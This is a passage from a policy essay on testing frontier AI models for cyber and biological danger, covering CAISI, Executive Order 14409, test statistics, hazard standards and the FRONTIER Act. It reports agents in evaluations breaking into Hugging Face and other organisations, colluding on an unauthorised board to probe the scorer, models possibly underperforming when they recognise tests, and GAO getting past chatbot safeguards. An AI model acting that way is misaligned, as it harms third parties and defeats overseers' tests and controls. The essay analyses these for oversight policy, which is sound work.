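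The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after their public release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that nobody outside the companies and the government had seen. Experts from other agencies can take part through a task force called TRAINS, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings. NIST describes the aim as "driving voluntary product improvements", so CAISI discusses bad results with the developer and can't stop a release.

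Its position has since weakened. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, Associated Press reported in November. It hired and dismissed a director within days in April. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. Two former officials said a White House office had recently asked the staff to report to it informally. Critics fear this will politicise the findings. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

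The centre has also largely stopped publishing its results. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), an opinion article by an AI governance consultant, the administration reportedly told the centre to do so days after the president signed the June executive order. NIST has still published the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that appeared in July, but governments have the least reason to suppress reports on foreign competitors' models.

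Britain's AISI does similar work to CAISI with far more money, and it publishes much more. Both rely on developers for early access to their models, and neither can compel developers to grant it.

Private evaluators make up the third group. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four of them (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Depending on the job, the evaluators can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible. Apollo Research will look at whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. METR will study alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during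 training.

This is deeper access than a government tester typically gets, but these four assessments mainly test whether a model behaves as intended and whether OpenAI would notice if it didn't. They won't show how much the model would help a gang or a would-be bioterrorist. Developers also choose their private evaluators, and the Associated Press points out that developers can limit the evaluators' access or do without them.

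OpenAI links the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that six technology companies signed with President Trump on September 29. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the signatories promised audits, outside evaluations, and internal controls in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it self-policing.

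### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), added a separate track for cyber capabilities and put the intelligence and security agencies in charge of it. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create two things with help from other officials.

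A classified benchmarking process assesses the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and sets the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models reach that level. Under a separate voluntary framework, developers can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners", who get it early to protect critical infrastructure. Developers can also help choose those partners.

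The 30 days therefore come before the release to trusted partners, which may be some time before the public release. If a developer first shared its model with hospitals and banks for two months, the government would have about three months to find a problem before the public release, but the order provides for government access only in the first month.

Nothing in Section 3 of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. A developer can skip the review, and one that takes part can release its model whatever the result. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, identifies the likely gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

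Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the administration finished the framework by its August deadline and that the tests in it are cybersecurity assessments. The administration had not published the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* said that officials told companies the tests would not apply to open-weight models.

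Nothing in the order covers biology, including the benchmark, the threshold and the purposes of early access. A model that could guide a novice through making a virus but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. CAISI's agreements leave room for biological tests because they cover national security risks in general, but they are also voluntary for developers. The order's focus on cyber risks is odd, given how much worse a mistake about biology could be. It makes more sense as a reaction to Mythos, which had just alarmed the government about hacking.

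### What a clean result can prove

Suppose the testers have Ferret attack the simulated hospital network ten times and it fails every time. If its true chance of success on each run is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The usual convention is to rule out a value of *p* only if it would make the observed result less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.26. Ten failures in a row are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a model that breaks in about a quarter of the time.

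For *n* clean runs the highest rate we can't rule out is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* once *n* is large.

| Runs without a success | Highest true success rate still compatible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even a 1% chance of success per attempt may be too high, because attackers can try more than once. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts would have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that overall chance down to 1%, the chance per attempt would have to be about 1 in 10,000, and testers would need some 30,000 runs without a success to show that it was that low.

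Whether that is practical depends on what a run involves. An automated system can send 30,000 jailbreak prompts in a short time, but attacks on a whole network are slower. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that rate, 300 runs would cost about $50,000, which is trivial for a developer, but would take more than six months one after another. To finish in 30 days, testers would need about seven copies of the network running side by side.

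The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but a good attacker learns a lot from his failures, which improves his later attempts. A developer can reduce the risk by closing an account after three suspicious requests. That cuts the attacker's 100 attempts to three, and his chance of success from 63% to 3%, unless he can keep opening new accounts. The bound also applies only to attacks like those the testers tried, so 300 failed attempts give little assurance about a clever prompt that none of the testers thought of.

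A success is much more informative than a failure, because a single one proves that the model can do the task, at least under the conditions of the test. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, which puts its true success rate at 78% or more, at the same level of confidence. So a modest number of runs can show that a model is dangerous. Showing that it's safe takes a very large number, and even then attacks that weren't tried might succeed. The burden of proof therefore matters in cybersecurity as it does in biology. Ten failures would clear Ferret under a law that restricts only proven dangers, but not under one that requires proof of safety.

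### How a test can miss a danger

The statistics are valid only if the model behaves in the test as it would outside it. It may not do so if it can tell that it is being tested. In one experimental training run at OpenAI in 2025, the rate at which the model showed signs of recognising a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. A model that recognises a test might underperform on a hacking task, or refuse a dangerous request that it would answer for a paying customer. This could happen without any intent to deceive, if training rewarded caution in situations that look artificial.

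One experimental run is weak evidence about the models that companies sell, but the problem could easily grow, because a more capable model should be better at spotting a fake hospital. A successful break-in still counts, because a model can't fake an ability it lacks. Failures and refusals are doubtful, because the model may be hiding what it can do. Testers can make these results more trustworthy by building tests from real material, by searching the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion, and by training a copy on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps. None of these methods is conclusive, particularly if the model doesn't write down its suspicions.

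Tests also go out of date. Models have already solved nearly all of AISI's longest hacking problems, and they beat Zero Energy sooner than AISI had predicted. Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, concluded from this pace that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours of completing its process, The Straits Times reported. That is a fair criticism of any statute that names a particular benchmark. It has less force against a statute that names the danger, such as taking over a defended network, and requires testers to use the hardest current test of it. An easy test that every new model passes still shows that they have all reached a level someone once thought alarming, but it can't distinguish a model at that level from one that is far more dangerous.

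Because the benchmark is classified, developers can't train their models on its questions, so a high score is more likely to reflect real ability. But outsiders can't tell whether the questions have become too easy, and the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody else with the right expertise can catch the NSA's errors.

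Thirty days is probably enough for a well-prepared team with its networks already built, but far too little for a laboratory trial in biology like Hong and colleagues'. De Mooy adds that OpenAI's two-week staged release of GPT-5.6 left it unclear when the testing period starts, what would justify extending it and what happens when it ends. A longer period would also delay defenders' access to the model, so it would be better to start testing earlier. Testers can work on checkpoints during training and use the last month to see what has changed, and the order at least allows developers to approach the government about models still in development. Slow biological trials could run continuously on whatever models are available, which would help testers judge how well quicker tests predict what people can do in a laboratory.

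That takes staff who can design a network like Zero Energy, notice that a model has cheated and argue with a developer's engineers, and the American centre has few of them. Computing isn't the bottleneck, because the centre's $10 million would pay for thousands of runs on such a network. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The Federation of American Scientists proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the standards the government uses. They have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity, and they don't depend on developers for income because their contracts restrict outside work. The federation concedes that another assessor would add time and cost. Using these research centres would still be quicker than building the same expertise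 from scratch at the American centre, which hasn't been able to keep a director.

Even a perfect test covers only the version of the model that was tested, and developers keep training models and adding tools to them after release. De Mooy notes that further training with relatively little computing power can change what a model does without taking it over a threshold based on computing power. CAISI's agreements allow for assessment after release, but somebody has to decide which changes require a new test. Retesting after every small update would overwhelm the testers, and letting developers decide would give them a reason to call every update small. A workable rule might require a short standard set of tasks after each update, and a full test whenever the score rises by more than a stated amount.

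### When the test itself does the damage

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorized. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to have done so mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

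At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Mythos 5 produced a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. ITPro reports that "misconfigurations" at an outside testing firm, Irregular, led to incidents involving models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. California has since sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, but the court has yet to rule on this.

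These accidents follow from the way a good capability test works. Testers take a very capable model, remove its safeguards, tell it to break into computers and leave it running for hours. Only the boundary around the test network keeps the model out of a real hospital's computers, and people make mistakes when setting it up. AISI itself made a configuration mistake in Zero Energy, which did no harm only because the exposed systems were simulated.

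On October 16, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for preventing and handling such incidents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying that the practices are meant particularly for unreleased agents with reduced safeguards ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's new term for AI). The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that get around the limits its operator has set. In a hacking test, an agent that attacks a real hospital instead of the simulated one has caused an incident, because the testers only instructed it to attack the simulation. If an outsider uses a planted message to trick the agent into attacking the real hospital, the agencies count the action as instructed, so it falls outside the definition.

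National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* recommends that, before a run, operators give the agent only the access it needs, use single-use machines, and limit network traffic to a list of approved addresses. They should assume that agents will often find and exploit any misconfiguration. During the run, they should keep the monitoring and logs out of the agent's reach and plant "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent goes where it shouldn't. After an incident, they should shut down the agents involved, pause similar ones, tell anyone whose systems were affected, and verify that the new controls would have caught the problem, for instance by replaying it.

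All ten practices are voluntary. National Law Review predicts that they will become the standard for judging whether a company acted reasonably, which would give them some force in court after an accident. That would be weak protection for another company that, like Hugging Face, never agreed to take part in a test. A law requiring predeployment testing would also increase the number of unrestrained models instructed to attack, so it should regulate testers as well as developers. An inspector could check for isolation, tamper-proof logs, automatic shutdown and prompt notice to victims before and after a run. These requirements should apply equally to government testers and private contractors, since a badly configured network is just as dangerous whoever set it up.

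Strict isolation makes a test less realistic. Real attackers look things up, download tools and rent servers, and a model cut off from the internet can do none of that, so its score may be too low. It may also be more likely to detect that it is being tested. Testers can recover some realism by copying a large part of the web and the usual software libraries into the closed network, though this costs money and the copy never fully matches the original. For models that can already take over a hardened network by themselves, these drawbacks are much less serious than another break-in at a company that had no part in the test.

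## The standard a model must meet

Suppose testers find that the imaginary model Ferret, with its safeguards off, takes over the simulated hospital network in 6 of 10 runs. With the safeguards on, an expert needs 200 hours to jailbreak it. An existing open-weight model takes over the same network in 4 of 10 runs. Given these results, some sensible approval criteria would allow Ferret's developer to release it, and others would not.

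### Five kinds of standard

A capability ceiling limits what a model can do without its safeguards. Ferret would fail a ceiling set at taking over such a network in one run out of ten. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a sample policy for developers well behind the leaders, uses a ceiling. A developer may treat its model as safe if, among other things, it scores substantially below both human experts and the frontier models of early 2024 on cheap tests of hazardous abilities. A ceiling still protects people after a jailbreak or a theft of the weights, so it suits open-weight models. But it also keeps the ability from defenders, and a ceiling low enough to make models useless to hacking gangs would now exclude the leading models.

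A residual risk standard limits the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has the company assess the inherent risk, reduce it, assess what is left, and decide whether to accept it. Ferret might pass, because few gangs can spend 200 expert hours on a jailbreak, but it would fail once someone posted a working jailbreak online. The standard also needs a definition of acceptable. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), part of a review of company policies, quotes one developer's aim that residual risk "remains at acceptable levels", which could describe almost any level of risk. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body, describes the alternative, a risk threshold that defines unacceptable likelihood or severity in numbers. A limit such as "a 1 in 10,000 chance per year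 of more than 50 deaths" would be clear, but nobody knows how to measure a model against it.

An added risk standard counts only the help that attackers couldn't get elsewhere. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a version of it to choose which dangers to track, requiring them to be "net new" as well as plausible, measurable, severe, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Ferret would probably pass, since the difference between 6 successes in 10 and 4 in 10 could easily be luck. As with Reflection's Beam, the result depends on the baseline, and a long series of small increases in risk could pass one at a time.

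Another approach is to sort models into hazard levels and require particular safeguards at each. OpenAI's High and Critical levels work like this. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company describes a Critical cyber model as one that can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. If Ferret were at a high level, the developer could release it once the safeguards for that level were in place. An inspector can check a list of safeguards much more easily than estimate the chance of a disaster, but this approach depends on someone having chosen the right safeguards for each level.

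Finally, the developer can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk of a particular release is acceptable. Ferret's developer might claim that a public release won't seriously help criminal gangs attack hospitals. It would break this into smaller claims: the filters catch nearly all requests for help with a break-in, monitors close an attacker's account before he gets far, and nobody can steal the weights. A reviewer looks for flaws in each claim. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, announced that the company had introduced safety cases. The company also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

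A safety case can cover things that no benchmark measures, such as whether the model behaved differently because it recognised the test. But the safety case is written by the company that wants to release the model, and a long argument is weaker than it looks. If the case depends on five independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 77%. The law also still has to set how much risk is acceptable, because a safety case is only a way of showing that a model meets a standard.

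Hazard levels look like the best basis for a law on models that developers serve from their own machines, with a safety case required at the highest levels because nobody can be confident that a fixed list of safeguards is enough there. For open-weight models, only a ceiling or an added risk standard makes much sense, because users can remove the safeguards.

### A common hazard scale

So far, developers have mostly set their own thresholds for what counts as dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. It notes that legislators use these policies as a reference, so one company's definition of "dangerous" could become law with little debate.

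Pressure to change this has grown. In September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Senate leaders to have the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that California set baseline standards for AI companies, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). On November 30, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined legislation that included mandatory safety thresholds, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

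*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned November proposal, calls for a common scale of hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define the levels and the safeguards each requires. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

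The proposal is based on two existing scales. The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities by how far serious harm could spread in an accident: around the work area, across the site, or beyond it. The category depends mainly on how much radioactive material the building holds, and analysts don't assume the safety systems will work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has four biosafety levels for laboratories. At level 1, students can handle harmless bacteria on an open bench. At level 4, which covers viruses such as Ebola, staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through gloves built into a closed cabinet.

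A similar scale for cyberattacks might have three levels. A level 1 model can explain known flaws and needs only ordinary terms of use. A level 2 model can break into small, weakly defended networks by itself, so its developer must filter requests and monitor accounts. A level 3 model can take over well-defended networks, so its developer must limit that ability to vetted users and protect the weights against foreign intelligence services. Based on AISI's results, Mythos Preview would be at level 2. The models that solved Zero Energy would probably be at level 3, though OpenAI could argue that a network without a human security team isn't well defended.

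That argument shows where the comparison with nuclear material fails. An inspector can weigh plutonium or identify a virus, but can learn how dangerous a model is only by trying hard to make it do dangerous things, and the result may change with the next update. A laboratory also admits only trained staff, whereas anyone can use a released model. And a model needs a separate level for each danger. Ferret is dangerous at hacking but mediocre at biology, so a single overall level would either restrict its biology tutoring needlessly or leave its hacking abilities open to too many people.

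Six months may be enough for the cyber levels, since AISI already has networks of varying difficulty. It is very short for biology, where even a large trial left wide uncertainty about how much AI helps novices. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), discussing a different framework, objected that even cyber and CBRN capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods, and that the framework left CAISI to develop them later with the firms it would be measuring. The institute also warned that Congress might override state laws before the federal methods existed, leaving no working rules in force.

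### What counts as a catastrophe

A standard can also be based on harm. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a developer's model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Some existing frontier AI laws use the same figures, as computer scientist Stephen Casper notes in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill in July. Trahan outlined changes on November 19, but no new text had appeared a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

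The bill adds several conditions. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the harm must come from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that isn't publicly available;
- acted without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
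- escaped the control of its developer or user.

These conditions matter more than the headline figures. Suppose a gang uses Ferret to attack 40 hospitals one after another and does $30 million of damage to each. The total is $1.2 billion, but no single attack comes close to $1 billion, so a court might find no catastrophic risk. A single self-spreading program that did the same damage would count as one. Because people directed the attacks, the developer could also argue that Ferret had only helped with a "cyber weapon", which the bill doesn't define. It is unclear whether that term covers a short input that crashes a patient records system.

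A recent test by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, is another hard case. GAO staff got around the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and obtained usable material for attack plans from each in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). Two plans involved bombing a crowd and two attacking the electricity grid with drones or firearms. GAO found that the details were "not novel" and that many were on the internet, but that AI had done in hours what could have taken weeks or months, as quoted in CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026).

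A bomb planned this way could kill 60 people and still fall outside the bill's definition, because an ordinary explosive isn't normally considered a chemical weapon and humans would have carried out the attack. If the plan had been for a biological weapon, the model's developer could have pointed to an exclusion for information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form". A regulator could reply that the separate facts were public but the finished plan wasn't. GAO's finding supports the regulator, because saving an attacker months of work is uplift even if every fact is public.

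The bill also uses two baselines for what is already available. The exclusion applies only if the information is available from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer couldn't rely on Kimi K3 giving the same answer. But the first condition covers only assistance that "is not publicly available", and help from Kimi K3 arguably is. Reflection's Beam might therefore pose a catastrophic risk under the exclusion's wording but not under the first condition's. Congress could fix this by using the same words in both clauses.

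### Showing that a model passes

The bill uses the term "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" to limit how much catastrophic risk a model may pose. Mitigation is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its residual catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. The standard therefore allows more residual risk in a model with greater expected benefits.

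To apply it to Ferret, somebody has to estimate those quantities. Suppose Ferret brings benefits worth $200 million a year, and a catastrophe would cost $20 billion, including a value for deaths and injuries. Ferret passes if the chance of a catastrophe is below 1% a year. Now suppose 20 gangs try to misuse it each year. Each has a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards, then a 5% chance of taking over a real network, and then a 1% chance that the attack spreads far enough to become a catastrophe. The yearly chance is about

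20 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Ferret passes comfortably on these estimates, but if each of the three probabilities is really three times as high, the yearly chance is 2.7% and it fails badly. An error of that size is easy to make. Jailbreak tests and simulated networks can narrow down the first two probabilities, but the third depends on how real networks are connected and how quickly people respond, which no test of the model measures.

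The balancing test also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, even though its benefits go to paying customers while the harm may fall on people who never used it. And once the benefits exceed the risk, the wording doesn't clearly require the developer to reduce the risk further. In the first calculation, the expected harm is $20 million a year. If a $1 million filter would halve that, it would prevent $10 million of harm a year, but Ferret passes without it. Congress could also require developers to adopt safeguards that cost much less than the harm they prevent.

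Under the bill, developers identify their own risk thresholds, subject to minimum requirements from the Commerce Department, and outside verifiers propose their own benchmarks for the department to approve. Two verifiers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Stan reported that Senate negotiators have wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies. Compliance would then depend on whether the developer had been reasonably careful, which is easier to judge than the probability of a catastrophe. But a careful developer can still produce a model that is too dangerous to release.

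A more practical statute would define the catastrophe and let a regulator decide which test results create a presumption of danger. For instance, the regulator could presume that a model poses a catastrophic cyber risk if the model, without its safeguards, takes over a defended network in more than 5% of test runs. The developer could then rebut the presumption with a safety case. Nobody would have to prove the exact chance of a disaster, and it would be clear who has to produce evidence.

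### Two kinds of mistake

Any such rule will sometimes clear a dangerous model and sometimes hold back a harmless one. Suppose developers submit 20 models in a year, 2 of which are dangerous, and the test catches 80% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. On average, it would clear 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 dangerous models and hold back 18 × 0.1 = 1.8 harmless ones.

The test flags 3.4 models on average (1.6 dangerous and 1.8 harmless), so slightly more than half of the models the regulator holds back are harmless. This happens because harmless models are nine times as common as dangerous ones, and it would make the regulator look incompetent even though the test is fairly good. There is also a 36% chance that the test clears at least one of the two dangerous models (1 − 0.8²).

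The regulator can make either mistake less common by moving the pass mark, but the other then becomes more common. The table assumes that the test scores of dangerous and harmless models follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to match the 80% and 10% above.

| Share of dangerous models caught | Share of harmless models flagged | Dangerous models cleared | Harmless models held back |
|---|---|---|---|
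| 50% | 1.7% | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 32% | 0.1 | 5.7 |
| 99% | 58% | 0.02 | 10.4 |

The best pass mark depends on how much harm a dangerous release does compared with wrongly holding back a harmless model. Raising the pass mark from 80% to 95% prevents 0.3 dangerous releases but holds back 3.9 more harmless models. That is worthwhile if one dangerous release does at least 13 times as much harm as one wrongly held model (3.9 ÷ 0.3). Raising it further to 99% is worthwhile only if the ratio is about 60 or more. The ratio may be far higher in biology, where an epidemic could kill millions and few people need the restricted help. A less strict pass mark could be right in cybersecurity, where a delay leaves many hospitals without a useful tool.

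OpenAI in effect chose a strict standard in August. It could not rule out that Astra was Critical, so it paused activities with the model that didn't meet its stricter security requirements. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI was still running tests. The rule is sensible for a short delay during testing, but it has serious drawbacks for a permanent restriction, because hardly any test can rule out a danger.

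A second test can reduce mistakes without simply trading one kind for the other. Suppose the regulator sets the first test at the 95% mark, gives every flagged model another test with the same accuracy, and holds back only the models that fail both. It then clears about 0.2 dangerous models instead of 0.4, and still holds back only 1.8 harmless ones. This works only if the two tests' errors are independent. A model that hides its abilities whenever it recognises a test may fool both, so the second test should use different methods and testers.

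These numbers also change as models improve. If 10 of the 20 models were dangerous, the original test would clear 2 of them and hold back only 1 harmless model. A regulator who kept the old pass mark because it had worked well would clear five times as many dangerous models as before.

### Public or secret criteria

The Trump administration has not made its own criteria public. Semafor reported that the White House had discussed the August framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but didn't plan to release the details.

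Secret criteria make it hard for a developer to plan. If Ferret's developer knows the standard before training ends, it can build the necessary safeguards in time. Otherwise it has to guess, and may restrict too much or learn of a problem a week before release. A mandatory review would make this worse. MeriTalk reported that under the American AI Security Act, the Commerce Department would write regulations for covered models. Unless those regulations explained what the NSA was looking for, a developer would learn the standard only when it received the agency's recommendations.

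A secret standard also makes favouritism hard to detect. A company outside the White House talks can't tell whether officials are holding its model to the same standard as OpenAI's or Anthropic's. A judge can't easily decide whether an agency followed its own rule if neither side can quote it.

There are also reasons for secrecy. Developers could train on a published test network, and criminals could learn from it which kinds of attack the testers had overlooked. In biology, a terrorist could use a precise list of the abilities that worry the government to decide what to work on. Anthropic faced this problem with its own policy. It published thresholds in general terms but shared its list of specific CBRN capabilities only with selected organisations, including the AI Safety Institute, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

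Semafor's columnist points out that governments don't approve medicines by secret methods or keep car safety tests secret, and says secrecy won't inspire confidence here either. But he also thinks there is little to hide yet, and that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. If he is right about its purpose, the secrecy is understandable, but the framework gives the public no assurance that the models are safe.

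A compromise is to publish the standard and keep the test items secret, as schools do with a syllabus and an exam paper. The public rule for Ferret might cover any model that, without safeguards, takes over a defended network in more than 5% of runs. Such a model could go on general release only if, with its safeguards on, expert jailbreakers failed to restore that ability within 100 hours. The network's layout, its flaws and the jailbreakers' prompts would stay secret. California's recommendations divide the work similarly. Licensed verifiers would turn the state's standards into testing procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026).

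This would give developers most of the predictability they need, since they could build their own networks of similar difficulty. Treating developers equally is harder, because this month's secret network may be easier than last month's. Testers can check by running the same older model on both. If GPT-5.6 Sol never breaks into last month's network but often breaks into this month's, this month's is easier, and the testers should adjust for that.

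Independent review is harder still. GAO published its findings but withheld its prompts and methods, and OpenAI responded by asking where the details in the plans had come from, MeriTalk reported. GAO referred the company to the report's methodology section. A company that could lose a product would want much more information. A judge or cleared outside experts could examine the secret test items privately, and the agency could publish retired items unless they would still help an attacker.

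Developers can also game a public pass mark. Suppose testers make 20 runs and pass any model that succeeds at most once (5%). A model whose true success rate is 15% still has about an 18% chance of passing. If its developer can submit five slightly different versions and release whichever passes, the chance that at least one passes is about 62%. The rule should therefore require more runs and count the results of all similar versions together. Testers should also run the model on machines they control, because a developer that hosts the test can record the questions.

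None of these problems is a reason to keep the standard secret. For cyber models, the administration could publish the level of ability that triggers a review, the number of test runs, the pass mark and how to contest a result, without giving attackers anything useful. For biological weapons, the public version would have to be vaguer, so outside experts with security clearance would have more to check.

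## Who decides, and with what legal power

A published standard wouldn't keep Ferret off the market unless someone had the legal power to apply it. The laws and bills of 2025 and 2026 give that power to different people. They differ most in who has to act first, who has to prove their case, and what happens to the model if the government does nothing. The last difference matters because an understaffed agency will often miss its deadlines, and whether the public gets the model then depends on what the law says about inaction.

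### Disclosure, audits and the European duties

Under the state laws, Ferret's developer first publishes its safety framework and a summary of its test results. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says California and New York already require both. The state can sue the developer only for breaking a duty, for example by hiding an incident or misreporting a test. A prosecutor who thinks Ferret is far too dangerous has no case if the developer described the danger honestly and followed its own framework. The outside evaluation that Illinois requires gives everyone better information, but the developer still makes the decision.

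The penalties are also small for companies of this size. California's S.B. 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is less than half an hour of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion a year.

The EU AI Act imposes heavier duties but doesn't require prior approval either. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must notify the European Commission, run adversarial tests, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can therefore challenge both Ferret's safeguards and the developer's description of them. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. But the Commission would have to establish the breach first, and by then Ferret might have been on sale for months.

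The Trump administration has resisted even disclosure laws. Utah's H.B. 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The administration wants a single, "minimally burdensome" national standard, and in December 2025 Trump directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

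### What OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed

OpenAI's blueprint of June 2, 2026 would add a compulsory test to the disclosure laws. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a model. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) goes through the blueprint provision by provision.

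If CAISI found that Ferret could take over hospital networks, the developer could publish that finding and release Ferret the same day. Khan concludes that the scheme works more like a well-funded government testing team with a disclosure duty than like a gate. She thinks publicity and liability are workable for most of the framework but weakest for the worst risks, because a lawsuit can't undo an epidemic. She also credits the blueprint with ensuring that no single official can block a company from releasing a model to the public.

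Anthropic went further eight days later. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed letting a government agency act against a developer in any of four situations:

- the developer hasn't completed and published the required reports and evaluations;
- its outside evaluator wasn't independent or qualified;
- the evaluator didn't get enough time or access;
- the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards on.

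The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer fixed the problem, and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use.

The framework also offers legislators several optional limits on this power. One would make the agency sue for these remedies instead of imposing them itself. In an emergency it could still take temporary measures, which would lapse if a court didn't uphold them. Another would stop the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. The decision about Ferret would then depend largely on an evaluator hired by its developer. Anthropic recognises that companies might look for the most lenient evaluator, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases.

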